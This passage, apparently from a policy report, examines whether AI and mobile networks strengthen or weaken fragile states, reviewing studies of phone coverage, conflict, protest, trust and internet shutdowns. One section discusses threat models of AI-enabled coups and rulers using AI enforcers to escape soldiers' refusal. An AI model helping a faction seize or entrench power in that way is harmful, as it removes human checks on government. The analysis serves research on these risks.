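The percentages also don't account for scale. If the attendance system would cover a million pupils and the statement would reach ten thousand readers, the expected reach is about 168,000 pupils against 4,900 readers. A state system that works now and then could still do more good than the group's tool does harm. But this comparison is incomplete, because violence can affect many more people than it touches directly, as when an attack on one school empties every classroom in the district.

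Most importantly, the calculation compares two kinds of job, and states and armed groups do both. A tax office in the capital can translate a letter with the same two complements as an armed group. An armed group that wants to govern a town, collecting taxes and running courts, needs records, staff and money, much as a ministry does. AI may therefore favour those who want to disrupt over those who want to administer, whichever side they are on.

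The main reply to Fishman is that armed groups are cautious about technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that failure does more harm to such groups than to a company. A failed experiment can expose a network or waste scarce money, and familiar methods still work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian expect groups to pick up AI as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They add that complex operations require trust, money, secrecy and experience, which AI does not supply. In the calculation, such operations are uses that need five or more complements.

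The two sides are closer than they seem. Fishman concedes that adoption will lag, and recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda and its associates were so slow to take up social media. Three years later they were using it in earnest. He still thinks such groups move faster than large government bureaucracies. In a fragile state, the relevant comparison is with the local ministry, and an armed group that takes three years to adopt AI might still do so first.

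CSIS also argues that AI will strengthen counterterrorism, for example by transcribing and translating phone calls, finding suspicious payments and tracking vehicles from the air. This argument is weaker for low-capacity states, because these tools also need complements, such as analysts to check false alarms. Byman and Subrahmanian add that small improvements matter most where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks. This describes several fragile states better than the United States, the main concern of much of their brief.

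### Rulers who need fewer people

AI could also weaken a state without helping its armed opponents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways soldiers and police limit a government. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do, if it harms them or their communities too badly. Both limits weaken if machines do more of their work. Abungu and colleagues similarly suggest that autocrats may prefer AI enforcers, which might be less likely to disobey out of conscience or seize power themselves.

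The same reasoning applies to a faction that wants to take power. A plotter today has to recruit officers, any of whom might refuse or report the plan. If software and machines could do part of the officers' work, the conspiracy could be smaller and easier to hide. The security forces and ministries would still exist, but people would obey whoever controlled the systems.

Some writers on AI safety expect coups of this kind to come first in developing countries that import AI. They reason that the product's safeguards reflect the laws and politics of the country that made it, and that a company or foreign government might help a local faction in return for minerals or political loyalty. Abungu and colleagues add that many of these countries have courts that rulers can influence, underfunded civil society organisations and a history of authoritarian government. Between 1960 and 1980, about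 25 of 45 African countries had one-party or military rule.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. The paper by Abungu and colleagues is mainly about "highly capable" systems, expected five to ten years after 2024, rather than chatbots or ordinary drones. Current machines need operators, mechanics, electricity and spare parts. A state that can't reliably pay a garrison would probably struggle to replace it with equipment, so the weakest states would be among the last to do so. These doubts apply less to a coup than to ruling the whole country, since plotters may need to control only a few places in the capital, where a foreign sponsor could supply the necessary staff, power and parts.

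Soldiers' independence also has benefits and risks in a fragile state, because an army that can refuse an unlawful order can also remove an elected president. Automation could protect a civilian government from its generals or a dictator from the public, depending on who controlled it. If a foreign vendor controlled it, the ruler would depend on that vendor instead of on soldiers.

Rethink Priorities describes a slower, economic way that AI could weaken institutions. In many countries, institutions improved because elites needed a productive workforce and had to offer something in return. Automation could reduce that need, and with it the public's bargaining power. Demand for the minerals in AI hardware could do similar damage by giving rulers income that doesn't depend on taxpayers. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, for example, unregulated mining of rare earths for Chinese chipmakers boomed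 and helped finance the military regime. The argument about labour seems less urgent in the poorest countries, where much work is farming or informal trade that AI can't yet do, but demand for minerals could do damage even where nobody uses AI.

Citizens could also stop using public services. A parent who trusts a foreign tutoring app more than the local school, or a trader who takes disputes to a private online service, has less reason to pay taxes or complain to officials. People with money and education would probably leave first, and officials tend to listen to them most. Everyone else would then depend on services with less money and fewer influential defenders.

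Private provision doesn't always hollow out a state, though. Many people in low-capacity states already pay for private schools, clinics and generators. A government that stopped running an ineffective advice service could spend the money on courts or roads, and its own staff could use the foreign tool to do their jobs better. Who provides the service matters less than whether people still pay taxes, obey rulings and expect the state to act when the private service fails.

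### Protection that stops at the border

Advocates of "societal resilience" expect some dangerous models to escape regulation, whatever governments do. They recommend preparing by securing software, monitoring misuse and strengthening services such as hospitals. Critics say relying on this approach could lead companies and regulators in rich countries to judge a model safe enough to release because their own societies could cope with it, even though it would also reach countries that could not.

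Evidence from cybersecurity gives this claim some support. The World Bank reports that high-income countries have more than 500 computer security incident response teams. Only six low-income countries have a team in the leading international forum for such teams. The first figure counts teams and the second counts countries, but the difference is still large. Countries with few specialists may also take longer to restore a damaged system, so the same attack could do more harm there.

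Some protection does reach low-capacity states. When a company fixes a flaw in a web browser, a phone in Niamey can receive the same update as a phone in New York if it is new enough and has a connection. Governments can also copy a security procedure or buy a monitoring service. Other defences are harder to copy because they depend on local staff and institutions. CSIS, for instance, cites Meta's safety and security workforce, which Meta puts at nearly 40,000 people, as one limit on terrorist propaganda. Those workers and their software can protect Hausa speakers only to the extent that they understand Hausa.

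Low-capacity states may face some of the harm from AI well before most of their citizens see any benefit. Low connectivity keeps many people in these states from using AI, and so from misusing it, but an attacker abroad can still reach a ministry's server.

These arguments leave open how cautious developers should be. Withholding an open-weight model could deny a useful tool to a health ministry as well as to an armed group, and if the skill-shortage argument is right, the ministry could lose a great deal. The resilience gap is a strong reason to include poor countries when judging the risks of a release, but a weaker reason to assume that every release harms them.

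### Observations that would tell the arguments apart

Counting users won't resolve these disagreements, because all four arguments are compatible with rapid adoption. Researchers would need to compare places that have the same tool but differ in one respect at a time:

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill shortage | Where power, data and management are similar, offices with the fewest trained staff gain most | Better-staffed offices gain more, as stronger firms did with the Kenyan business assistant |
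| Complements | A tool works in well-supplied districts and fails in others | Poorly supplied offices keep a useful tool running without help |
| Small groups | Armed groups adopt tools before ministries do, and carry out tasks they could not manage before | Groups use AI mainly to do familiar tasks a little faster |
| Hollowing from within | Rulers keep control after soldiers refuse orders, or services improve while fewer people pay taxes | Rulers still fall when soldiers desert them, and people who get better services pay more tax |

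Lower-capacity offices should gain more from AI than other offices if the skill-shortage argument is right, and less if the complements argument is right. The gains might instead peak in the middle, among offices that lack experts but have electricity, usable records and managers who act. A trial that included only well-run pilot offices would miss this pattern.

Evidence about armed groups needs a similar comparison. If an insurgent uses a chatbot to write a statement, the group has access to the tool, but it may have been issuing statements for years. A new ability, or a task that now takes two people where it once took ten, would be better evidence of a gain. Researchers would also have to check whether the government the group is fighting had gained as much over the same period.

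Hollowing out would take the longest to detect, because higher tax receipts would look the same in the first year whether the tax office's own staff or a contractor ran the model. The difference would appear only when the contract ended or the office had to change the model without the contractor's help.

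## Statistical studies of mobile coverage and armed violence

Phone companies extend their networks a few towers at a time, so one valley may have a signal for years before the next one does. Researchers have used this uneven rollout to compare armed violence in places with and without coverage. They found that coverage is associated with more recorded conflict across Africa but fewer insurgent attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan.

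A simple comparison of places with and without mobile coverage would be misleading, because companies usually build first in towns and along main roads, which armed groups also want to control. Security can also affect where masts go. After Naxalite rebels in India attacked phone masts, for example, the government planned to put new ones on police bases. A difference in violence between Indian villages with and without a signal might therefore reflect the presence of police rather than mobile coverage.

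### More recorded conflict in Africa

A rebellion needs people to take risks for a cause that would benefit them even if they stayed at home. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, argue that phones make this problem easier to solve, because organisers can coordinate distant supporters and track who takes part. To test this, they divided Africa into cells of about 55 by 55 kilometres and matched data on phone coverage to the locations of organised violence.

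They found that conflict was significantly more likely in cells with coverage. According to Shapiro and Weidmann, the chance that a conflict database would record an event in a cell the following year was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher if the cell had coverage.

The relative size of that increase depends on how common such events already were. If 20 of the 1,000 cells would have had one anyway, the risk has risen by a quarter to a half. If 100 would have, it has risen by a tenth at most. Pierskalla and Hollenbach regard the effect as substantial, but their measure doesn't capture how violent a place becomes, because a cell with one event counts the same as a cell with fifty.

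Companies' choice of sites could produce this pattern even if phones had no effect, so Pierskalla and Hollenbach also used panel methods and instrumental variables. Panel methods follow the same cells over time, which can remove the influence of fixed features such as mountains or distance from the capital. Instrumental variables rely on something that affects where companies build but has no other connection to violence. The result held with both methods. But if coverage makes attacks more likely to be recorded, neither method can correct for that.

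### Ethnic groups in 121 countries

In *Ethnic conflict goes mobile* (2015), Bailard looked for the same effect among ethnic groups instead of map cells, because groups organise rebellions. The study covered 599 groups in 121 countries from 2007 to 2009. Bailard measured the share of each group's territory that had a signal, giving more weight to more populated areas. The outcome was whether the group was fighting its government in a given year in a conflict that had killed at least 25 people.

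Each extra percentage point of coverage raised the odds of conflict by about 2 per cent. A ten-point rise would increase the odds by about a fifth, so a group's chance of conflict in a given year would go from, for example, 2 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. The estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval would include no effect. It is significant at the 5 per cent level when the sample is limited to the 103 countries with fewer than 34 landlines per 100 people.

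Three years is also a short time for coverage to change, so much of the comparison is between different groups. Bailard controlled for past conflict, national income and how rural each group's territory was, among other things, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured.

Coverage made a clear difference for groups excluded from political power but none for groups that held it. It also mattered more in less democratic countries and for groups in rural territory, where every message once had to go by messenger. In the countries with the lowest living standards, however, coverage had no significant effect. Bailard suggests that groups there may lack the health or resources to fight, even if they can communicate easily. Many low-capacity states have similarly low living standards, so this result is more relevant to them than the global average is.

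### How phones can create conflict on paper

A conflict database can include an attack only if someone reports it. People with phones can tell friends and relatives elsewhere about an attack that outsiders might otherwise never have heard of. New mobile coverage can therefore raise the number of recorded attacks without changing the number that happen. Researchers call this reporting bias, and Shapiro and Weidmann raise it as an objection to the African study.

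A fairly small improvement in reporting would be enough to produce the African result, as these invented numbers show:

| | No coverage | Coverage, same violence | Coverage, less violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack happens in a cell | 5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Chance that someone records it | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Chance of a recorded attack | 3% | 3.75% | 3.6% |

In the middle column, recorded conflict rises by 0.75 percentage points even though actual conflict does not change. That increase is within the range that Shapiro and Weidmann give for Africa. In the last column, phones appear to increase violence even though they reduce it.

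Attacks can also be recorded in the wrong place. Much of the African data comes from news reports, which often name only the nearest large town, and the database's compilers then place the attack there. Phone companies build in large towns first, so an attack in an uncovered village may be counted in a covered grid cell.

Shapiro and Weidmann estimated how large reporting bias would have to be to account for the whole African result. Following the same cells over time removes bias from some lasting differences between them that geographic data do not capture. Reporting bias that changes over time would have to be about 78 per cent as large as the bias from those differences. They think this is a lot to expect, but conclude that the true effect is probably much smaller than the estimates. Their calculation doesn't measure how many attacks went unreported. To measure that, researchers would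 need a second record of attacks that didn't depend on phones.

Bailard also names reporting as a major concern, but it probably affects her study less, since a conflict with at least 25 deaths is harder to miss than a single attack. Her study therefore supports the African finding, but only weakly, because the estimate is so imprecise.

### Fewer attacks in Iraq

Reporting bias is less of a problem in Iraq, where the US-led Coalition's own forces recorded attacks whether or not nearby villagers had phones. Shapiro and Weidmann used Coalition reports of 168,730 attacks between February 2004 and February 2009, excluding those they could identify as attacks on civilians or rival insurgents. If phones had improved these records too, attacks would have appeared to rise, but the researchers found that they fell.

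Fewer than a tenth of Iraqis lived in areas with mobile coverage at the start of 2004. Five years later one company, Zain, reported more than 10 million subscribers. Shapiro and Weidmann studied 2,416 of Zain's towers, using locations and switch-on dates that the company gave them.

The results depend on when the company chose to build towers. If crews had waited for fighting to die down, the towers would have seemed to reduce violence. People who built the network said violence hadn't led to major changes in its design, and crews managed to work in Fallujah in 2004 and Ramadi in 2006. The builders blamed many delays on officials and on disputes over who owned a site. Shapiro and Weidmann found no consistent link between a district's violence and the dates of its new towers. But building slowed across the country at the height of the war, so they also had to remove national trends in violence.

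Using data from 63 districts, they first tested whether attacks fell in the month after a district gained towers. The estimated effect was negative in all seven versions of the analysis. In the strictest version, which also removed each province's average trend, 1.8 extra towers were associated with 1.1 fewer attacks in the following month, about 10 per cent of the average. This estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect faded after about two months. In Sunni and mixed districts, where most of the fighting took place, the fall was about 12 per cent.

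In the second analysis, Shapiro and Weidmann counted attacks near each of 1,859 towers in the 120 days before and after it went live, within 4 kilometres in cities and 12 in the countryside. This analysis is more convincing because it compares towers that brought a signal to new areas with towers that only added capacity where people could already make calls. If Zain had simply been good at predicting where violence would fall, attacks should have dropped around both kinds.

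Attacks fell around towers that brought new coverage but did not fall significantly around other towers. Where at least half of a tower's area was new to the network, there were 0.67 fewer attacks per fifteen days than expected from the change around other towers. Shapiro and Weidmann describe this reduction as about 40 per cent of the average. They also give a larger figure of 0.9 fewer attacks, or more than half the average, but it seems to include a small fall around the other towers, so the smaller figure is the better estimate of the effect of new coverage.

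Violence also fell faster in the 4 kilometres beyond the new coverage areas than in similar rings around existing ones, which suggests that insurgents didn't simply move most of their attacks nearby. Insurgents did change their tactics, though. Roadside bombings fell the most, while attacks from a distance, such as mortar fire, rose in some versions of the analysis. Residents can see and report less when attackers fire from outside their village.

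### Were villagers informing?

Shapiro and Weidmann think phones reduced violence in Iraq mainly by making informing safer. Intercepted calls could also explain the fall, so they tried to separate the two by comparing violence across whole districts with violence around individual towers. Interception mostly helps troops find senior insurgents, who move around, so it should reduce violence across a district without a special effect near the new tower. Residents know about their own neighbourhood, so their tips should also reduce violence near the tower. The fall around individual towers therefore suggests that tips were the main cause, as does the larger fall in Sunni areas, where informers had been in the most danger and the Coalition had the most trouble running sources.

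Shapiro and Weidmann acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because there were no unclassified records of tips or intercepts. Troops also did not find and clear a significantly larger share of roadside bombs after towers arrived, which fits less well with the idea that tips reduced violence. Tips could still have reduced it by leading troops to stores of weapons before insurgents planted the bombs.

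For *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence*, Shaver (2016) later obtained records of actual tips. British forces ran a telephone hotline in the Basra region of southern Iraq, and the UK's Ministry of Defence released the hotline's daily call counts for just under a year in total. Between June 2006 and February 2007, about 1 per cent of calls were tips, or roughly four a day. Nearly all the rest were malicious calls, nuisance calls or mistakes. On the worst day, the line received 2,122 such calls and nine tips.

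Much of this was a deliberate attempt to block the line, which callers managed with ordinary phones and no AI. Iraq's national hotline had the same problem, and its operators could answer only about one call in five. They wrote about 120 useful reports a day, most of which led to no response.

The tips that got through in Basra seem to have been useful. Shaver found that troops discovered more bombs and weapons stores in the two weeks after the number of tips rose. Bombings and mortar attacks fell after about a week. Gunfights increased at first, possibly because troops were raiding places that callers had named. Attacks overall showed no clear change. Shaver found no sign that insurgents used false tips to draw troops into ambushes.

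These estimates are fragile. The full model uses 84 daily terms, plus one for each week, to explain changes over only 310 days, so some apparent patterns could be due to chance. The hotline was also open throughout, so the study can show what happened after more people called, but not what would have happened without phones.

Its documents show more clearly what a tip line requires. British advisers and linguists helped operators to judge calls, and contractors with experience in Northern Ireland followed up promising callers. At the national call centre, Iraqi operators ended up living at work because the journey home was dangerous. More than 80 per cent of them refused to move to the interior ministry, which Shia militias had infiltrated, because they feared being killed for taking reports about those militias. Phoning in a tip can hide an informer from the neighbours, but it offers little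 protection if the armed group has people in the ministry that answers the call.

### The edge of the signal in Afghanistan

Shapiro and Weidmann decided that they could not use their method in Afghanistan because the country's largest phone company took violence into account throughout its expansion and often had to switch towers on or off when local Taliban commanders asked. Gonzalez (2022), in *Mobile Phone Access and Insurgent Violence*, made the comparison using hills instead of the dates when towers were built.

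A phone signal weakens gradually with distance and obstacles, but a phone stops working abruptly when the signal drops below a certain strength. Near that limit, a small ridge can determine whether a village has service. Gonzalez divided Afghanistan into cells of one square kilometre and estimated the signal in each from tower locations and a detailed terrain map. Comparing cells just above the limit with cells just below it, a method economists call regression discontinuity, gives a natural experiment because neither the phone company nor the Taliban chose which side of the limit a cell was on.

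In 2012, about 4 per cent of cells just below the limit had at least one insurgent attack, according to military records. The rate just above the limit was about 2.4 percentage points lower, less than half as high. The gap was larger near roads and populated areas, and in the morning, when people were more likely to notice insurgents. Near roads and populated areas, bombs also failed more often where there was coverage. Gonzalez takes these patterns as evidence that villagers were informing on insurgents.

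Several features of the study make the exact size of the effect uncertain. On the scale Gonzalez uses, phones lose service between 95 and 105 units, depending on the network. Gonzalez set the cutoff at 97, partly because a graph of the attacks showed a clear jump there. Choosing a cutoff by looking at the attack data makes a jump easier to find, even if part of it is chance. Cells on either side of the cutoff also differed in elevation and slope, which could affect fighting directly, but Gonzalez got similar results after adjusting for both.

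The Taliban's night-time shutdowns may also explain the morning result. A cell that Gonzalez counts as covered may have had no service after dark, which would make coverage appear to matter more in the morning even if villagers were no better able to see insurgents then.

Insurgents might also have shifted some attacks a short distance, from covered cells into nearby dead spots. If the chance of an attack had been 2.8 per cent everywhere, then fell to 1.6 per cent in covered cells and rose to 4 per cent in the dead spots, the gap would be 2.4 points with no fewer attacks in total. In Iraq, violence also fell beyond the new coverage areas, which is some evidence against such a shift, but comparing cells on either side of a coverage boundary cannot rule it out.

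Even so, the Afghan study matters because it reaches the same conclusion as the Iraqi one in a different way. However, in Gonzalez's version of the game model, making informing safer has no effect where support for the insurgents is strong enough, yet coverage reduced attacks even in areas where local norms favoured the insurgents. Either those areas contained enough people willing to inform, or interception contributed more to the reduction than Gonzalez's account suggests.

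### Why the results point in opposite directions

The studies differ in more than their location:

| Study | Comparison | Source of violence records | Change with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierskalla and Hollenbach | Cells 55 km across in Africa | Largely news reports | Chance of a recorded event up 0.5 to 1 point |
| Bailard | 599 ethnic groups in 121 countries | Conflict databases | Odds of conflict up about 2% per point of coverage |
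| Shapiro and Weidmann, districts | 63 Iraqi districts, month by month | Military reports | Attacks down about 10% after 1.8 extra towers |
| Shapiro and Weidmann, towers | 1,859 areas around Iraqi towers | Military reports | Attacks down about 40% |
| Gonzalez | Afghan cells 1 km across, at the edge of the signal | Military reports | Chance of an attack down 2.4 points, from about 4% |

Both studies that found a fall in violence covered places where a large, well-equipped foreign force was fighting beside the government and could act on tips. Many African governments are less able to act on them (a lower γ in the game model), which is probably the most important explanation for the difference in results. Much of the ability to act on tips to the Basra hotline came from outsiders, and even with their help most reports to the national line went unanswered.

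Bailard's results don't fully fit the idea that phones helped rebels most where governments were weakest, because the effect was close to zero in the poorest countries, where it should have been largest. But living standards are only a rough guide to state capacity, and people in the poorest countries may have had a signal without being able to afford a phone. Both sides there may also have lacked what they needed to take advantage of phones. A direct test would use the same kind of records throughout and compare districts where security forces could respond with districts where they couldn't. Shapiro and Weidmann adjusted for the number of Coalition combat units in each district, which barely changed their results, but this doesn't show whether towers worked better where there were more troops.

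Phones might also have different effects at different stages of a conflict. Shaver suggests that they help a weak group mobilise against a state, but help the state once fighting has begun, because the group loses some of its advantage in local knowledge. The African study measures whether a cell had any recorded violence, while the Iraqi one counts attacks in a war already under way. All but 72 of the 1,859 Iraqi tower areas had at least one attack, so a yes-or-no measure would have revealed almost nothing there.

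Both findings could therefore be correct. Suppose that phones raise the number of districts with an insurgency from 4 to 5 in every 100, but reduce attacks in each from 50 a year to 35. A study of whether conflict occurs would find an increase of one percentage point, while total attacks per 100 districts would fall from 200 to 175 a year. The choice of measure isn't the whole explanation, since Gonzalez also used a yes-or-no measure in Afghanistan and found a fall. But Afghanistan was already at war, so phones may still help start conflicts and then help governments fight them. Bailard's data can't show whether they do, because her measure combines new conflicts with continuing ones.

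Differences in the records probably also account for some of the gap. News-based data tend to exaggerate violence in places with mobile coverage, and the military reports avoid much of that problem. But the military reports include only attacks that soldiers or their allies know about, and the Iraqi analysis also leaves out known attacks on civilians. If a militia stopped attacking patrols and concentrated on taxing and threatening residents, such data would show an improvement in security.

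The evidence that phones reduce insurgent attacks is stronger than the evidence that they increase conflict, but it comes from Iraq, where foreign troops were present. A new tower is unlikely to bring the 40 per cent fall in attacks seen there to a low-capacity state without foreign troops. The African estimates are more relevant to such a state, and they suggest a small increase in the risk of conflict, some or all of which may reflect better reporting.

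### From phone calls to mobile internet

Research since 2020 has not resolved the disagreement. Gonzalez's Afghan study strengthens the case that coverage can reduce attacks. Work on Africa from 2021, which uses satellite data on night-time light to track economic growth, finds that coverage increases conflict, but less so where growth is higher. If that is right, the effect of a new tower depends partly on whether jobs and trade come with it. Like the earlier studies, both measure phone coverage rather than mobile internet, so their results apply to 3G or satellite service only by inference.

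Mobile internet may help governments less than the first phone signal did. In Iraq, attacks fell where people gained coverage but not where they already had it. An informer who can already make a call gains little extra safety from a faster connection. An armed group may gain more, since it can use that connection to share video, reach distant supporters or consult a chatbot. Encrypted messages are also harder to intercept than ordinary calls.

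Bailard similarly expected phones to do more to help groups organise than to give them reasons to fight, because most phone conversations were between two people. Someone who hears about a neighbour's arrest may see it as one family's bad luck. Social media can show a whole community hundreds of similar arrests, which could turn private complaints into a shared grievance. That might make rebellion more likely, though it could also lead people to protest peacefully or pressure an armed group.

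Satellite internet would be harder to study with these methods. Terminals don't depend on phone towers, so the ridges that gave Gonzalez a natural experiment would no longer separate people with a connection from people without one. Researchers would need records of who had terminals and when, which aren't publicly available for smuggled terminals.

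## Studies of phones, the internet, protest and government control

Most people who gain a phone signal never join an armed group or inform on one, but they may use the phone to arrange a march or read about a minister's foreign bank account. Economists and political scientists have therefore also measured how coverage affects protest and trust in government. Some governments respond by monitoring the networks, some by switching them off, and a few by doing both.

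### Lightning, recessions and protest

Towns that get mobile coverage early also tend to have more protests, which makes it hard to tell whether phones cause protest. Manacorda and Tesei (2020) used lightning to get around this problem in their study of Africa between 1998 and 2012, when most phones there could do little more than call and text. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), who later borrowed the method in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, explain that lightning causes power surges, which make a network more expensive to run and maintain. Stormy areas therefore tend to get coverage later, for a reason unrelated to politics.

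In a hypothetical example, stormy areas have 20 percentage points less coverage than calm ones and, during a recession, two fewer protests per million people. Dividing the gap in protests by the gap in coverage (2 ÷ 0.2) gives an estimated ten more protests per million people with full coverage than with none. Storms also bring rain, which affects harvests and perhaps protest, so researchers have to rule out rain as the cause of the gap in protests.

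Phone coverage helped people act on grievances they already had. Manacorda and Tesei found that it increased protest during economic downturns, when people have more to complain about and less to lose by missing a day's work.

In *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2018), Christensen and Garfias used detailed maps of mobile phone coverage and protest around the world from 2007 to 2014. They compared changes in protest in places that gained a signal with changes over the same years in places that didn't. Coverage raised the probability of protest by more than half its average level. For example, if 2 per cent of localities had a protest in a typical year, a new signal would raise the figure to more than 3 per cent.

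Christensen and Garfias suggest two reasons why phone coverage might increase protest. Phones make a protest easier to organise, and they let more people find out if the police break it up violently. A government that expects a large and angry audience may leave the protesters alone, which makes protest safer. In support of the second reason, Christensen and Garfias found a larger effect where a new signal connected a locality to a larger share of the country's citizens. But that pattern also fits the first reason, because someone with more contacts can invite more people to a march.

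Christensen and Garfias can't rule out that phone companies expanded into towns where unrest was about to rise anyway. Manacorda and Tesei's lightning method deals with this problem better. Reporting bias could also inflate protest counts drawn from the news, but Manacorda and Tesei avoid much of it by also using surveys that asked people whether they had protested. Together, the two studies provide good evidence that phones increase protest, and it is stronger than any existing evidence that phones increase armed conflict.

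### Why a protest is not a loss of capacity

Protesters usually want to change a government's decisions, which doesn't in itself make the government less able to carry out its decisions. People who march for a clinic or a lower fuel price generally think the government could provide it. Protests can also help a government that has few other sources of information, because ministers can learn from them which districts have no teachers.

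Police restraint is similarly hard to interpret. If a government stops beating protesters because too many people would hear about it, the police are as able to use force as before, but using it would do the government more political harm. It would suggest a loss of state capacity if the police refused the order, or if protesters closed the port and nobody could reopen it.

Protest reduces state capacity when it stops officials from working for long periods, or when it removes a government and the administration collapses with it. In a fragile state, an armed group may also take advantage of the disorder. Protest counts don't distinguish these cases from a peaceful march that got a road repaired, so a 50 percent rise in the probability of protest is very weak evidence about whether phones weakened the states concerned.

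### Mobile internet and trust in government

Trust in government bears more directly on state capacity, because a state with few inspectors and police depends heavily on people paying taxes and obeying rules without being forced to. People may be less willing to do so if they think officials will steal the money.

Guriev and colleagues used Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to study how third-generation (3G) mobile networks affected trust in government. Over those years, 3G let people browse the web and share video from their phones for the first time. The researchers compared regions of the same country that gained 3G at different times. In the average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent, and raised the share of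 people who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from an average of 77 per cent. In a region that went from no coverage to full coverage, confidence would fall by about 6.4 points.

Several checks support a causal reading. Confidence didn't start to fall before 3G arrived, and the lightning method gave similar results. People with 3G did not become less satisfied with their lives or more pessimistic about the future, so they weren't just unhappier in general. They also didn't lose confidence in the local police. Guriev and colleagues expected this, since people can see how the local police behave but have to rely on reports to judge a national government.

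The average conceals large differences between countries:

| Setting | Change in approval of the government after 3G arrives |
|---|---|
| The government censors the internet | No effect |
| The internet is uncensored | Falls |
| The internet is uncensored, but the government controls newspapers and broadcasting | Falls further |
| The country is among the least corrupt, such as Denmark or Switzerland | Rises |

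3G increased internet use in censored countries too, but it didn't change opinions there, which suggests that independent political information caused opinions to fall elsewhere. The result for the least corrupt countries also supports this explanation, because people there who read more about their governments seem to have been pleasantly surprised.

Guriev and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose that a corrupt government has a 0.8 chance of producing a scandal in a given year and an honest one has a 0.2 chance. A citizen who thinks the government is 50 per cent likely to be corrupt raises this to 80 per cent on learning of a scandal, and lowers it to 20 per cent on learning that there was none. A citizen who starts at 90 per cent rises only to about 97 per cent after a scandal. News of corruption changes minds most where people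 don't already expect it. Consistent with this, the survey data show that an actual corruption case affected opinion more in 3G areas than elsewhere, and that the difference was larger in countries with less corruption overall.

In low-capacity states where nearly everyone already assumes that ministers steal, further exposure of corruption may reduce trust in the government only slightly, but it may also put little new pressure on the government to stop the theft.

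The researchers could not test how much of the fall came from false stories about governments and how much from true ones. The difference matters for state capacity because a government may come under pressure to administer better when people learn about real theft, but reducing theft won't restore trust lost over a false story.

Most of the 116 countries are also not low-capacity states, although the average effect was negative on every continent and larger among rural, poorer and less educated people. Alex Yeandle's 2025 study of remote rural areas in sub-Saharan Africa provides more direct evidence. According to Poli Sci Data's *How Mobile Phones Lower Rural Trust in African Governments*, people there came to trust their governments less as phones put them in regular contact with distant relatives, especially those in cities. Those relatives may have described services their villages lacked.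 Worldwide, by contrast, older networks for calls and texts had, if anything, a slightly positive association with approval of government. In very isolated places, a phone call may bring as much political news as the internet does elsewhere.

These studies do not show that governments lost the ability to act. They did not measure whether people who trusted the government less also paid less tax or ignored more court rulings. Without such measurements, lower trust is best treated as a warning that a state could hollow out rather than as evidence that it has.

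### Internet access and killing in Syria

A government that cuts off its citizens' internet access also loses the chance to read their messages. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) examined this trade-off during the Syrian civil war. Gohdes argues that when people are online, a government can learn who its opponents are and where to find them, which is especially useful in areas it doesn't fully control. Restricting access makes it harder for opponents to organise, but the government's forces then know less about whom to target.

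EFF, an American digital rights group, reports that Gohdes first compared daily records of government killings with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. Killings rose sharply just before and during the outages. Gohdes then compared areas within the country, using machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of killings into targeted and untargeted ones. The government carried out more targeted killings where the internet was more accessible, while more of the violence was indiscriminate where access was restricted.

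The association between outages and killings may not be causal, because the regime controlled both. If commanders cut the internet to prepare for a planned offensive, killings would rise during the outage even if the outage had no effect. Fighting can also cause outages by destroying cables and masts. Deaths are harder to document offline, so reporting bias probably makes the rise in total killings look smaller than it was. But the same bias could exaggerate the finding on targeting. A killing can be classed as targeted only if the record includes some detail about the victim and the circumstances, which reports from a cut-off town may lack.

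Even with these doubts, the Syrian evidence suggests that the internet can help governments as well as threaten them. Access seems to have been useful to a regime that had large intelligence services and forces ready to act on what they learned. CPH Tech Policy Brief's *Repression in the digital age*, which summarizes Gohdes's later book, notes that many autocracies have expanded internet access while also developing ways to control it. A low-capacity state might intercept the same messages but lack the forces to act on them.

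Despite its better targeting, the Syrian government fell in December 2024, when much of its army stopped fighting. A regime can therefore get better at finding its opponents while losing the loyalty of its own soldiers.

### The 2013 blackout in north-east Nigeria

In May 2013 Nigeria's government declared a state of emergency in Adamawa, Borno and Yobe, the three states where Boko Haram was strongest. The army then shut down the ordinary mobile networks there, cutting off 12 million people in an area about the size of England. *Silencing Boko Haram* (Jacob and Akpan, 2015) studied the shutdown using records of attacks, interviews with security officials and six discussion groups with 46 local opinion leaders in Adamawa.

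The authorities had required all SIM card owners to register their cards by January 2012. These records, along with phone intercepts, had helped them trace several Boko Haram commanders. Boko Haram retaliated by bombing phone masts. It also destroyed masts before raids so that villagers couldn't call for help. The army used the same tactic when it shut down the networks, but the police could still communicate because they had received handsets that worked on a separate network.

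Officers told Jacob and Akpan that the blackout worked. Fighters could no longer call in reinforcements from other areas, and the army surprised many of their camps. The figures seem to support them, since there were 52 attacks in the three months before the blackout and 26 during it. But the blackout lasted only seven weeks, from 23 May to 12 July, so the totals need converting to daily rates:

| | Three months before | Blackout | Three months after |
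|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 89 | 51 | 92 |
| Attacks | 52 | 26 | 40 |
| Attacks per day | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Deaths from attacks | 519 | 124 | not reported |
| Deaths per day | 5.8 | 2.4 | not reported |

Attacks per day fell by only about an eighth during the blackout, and they fell further after phone service returned. Jacob and Akpan describe attacks as increasing once service returned, but only the total rose, not the daily rate. The drop in deaths is much larger and harder to dismiss, although a few very deadly attacks can account for most of the deaths in such short periods.

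The start date is also uncertain. The Associated Press (2013) reported on 16 May, a week before the date Jacob and Akpan give, that it could not reach officials' mobile phones in Yobe and a neighbouring state. If service had stopped by then, the "before" column includes some days of blackout.

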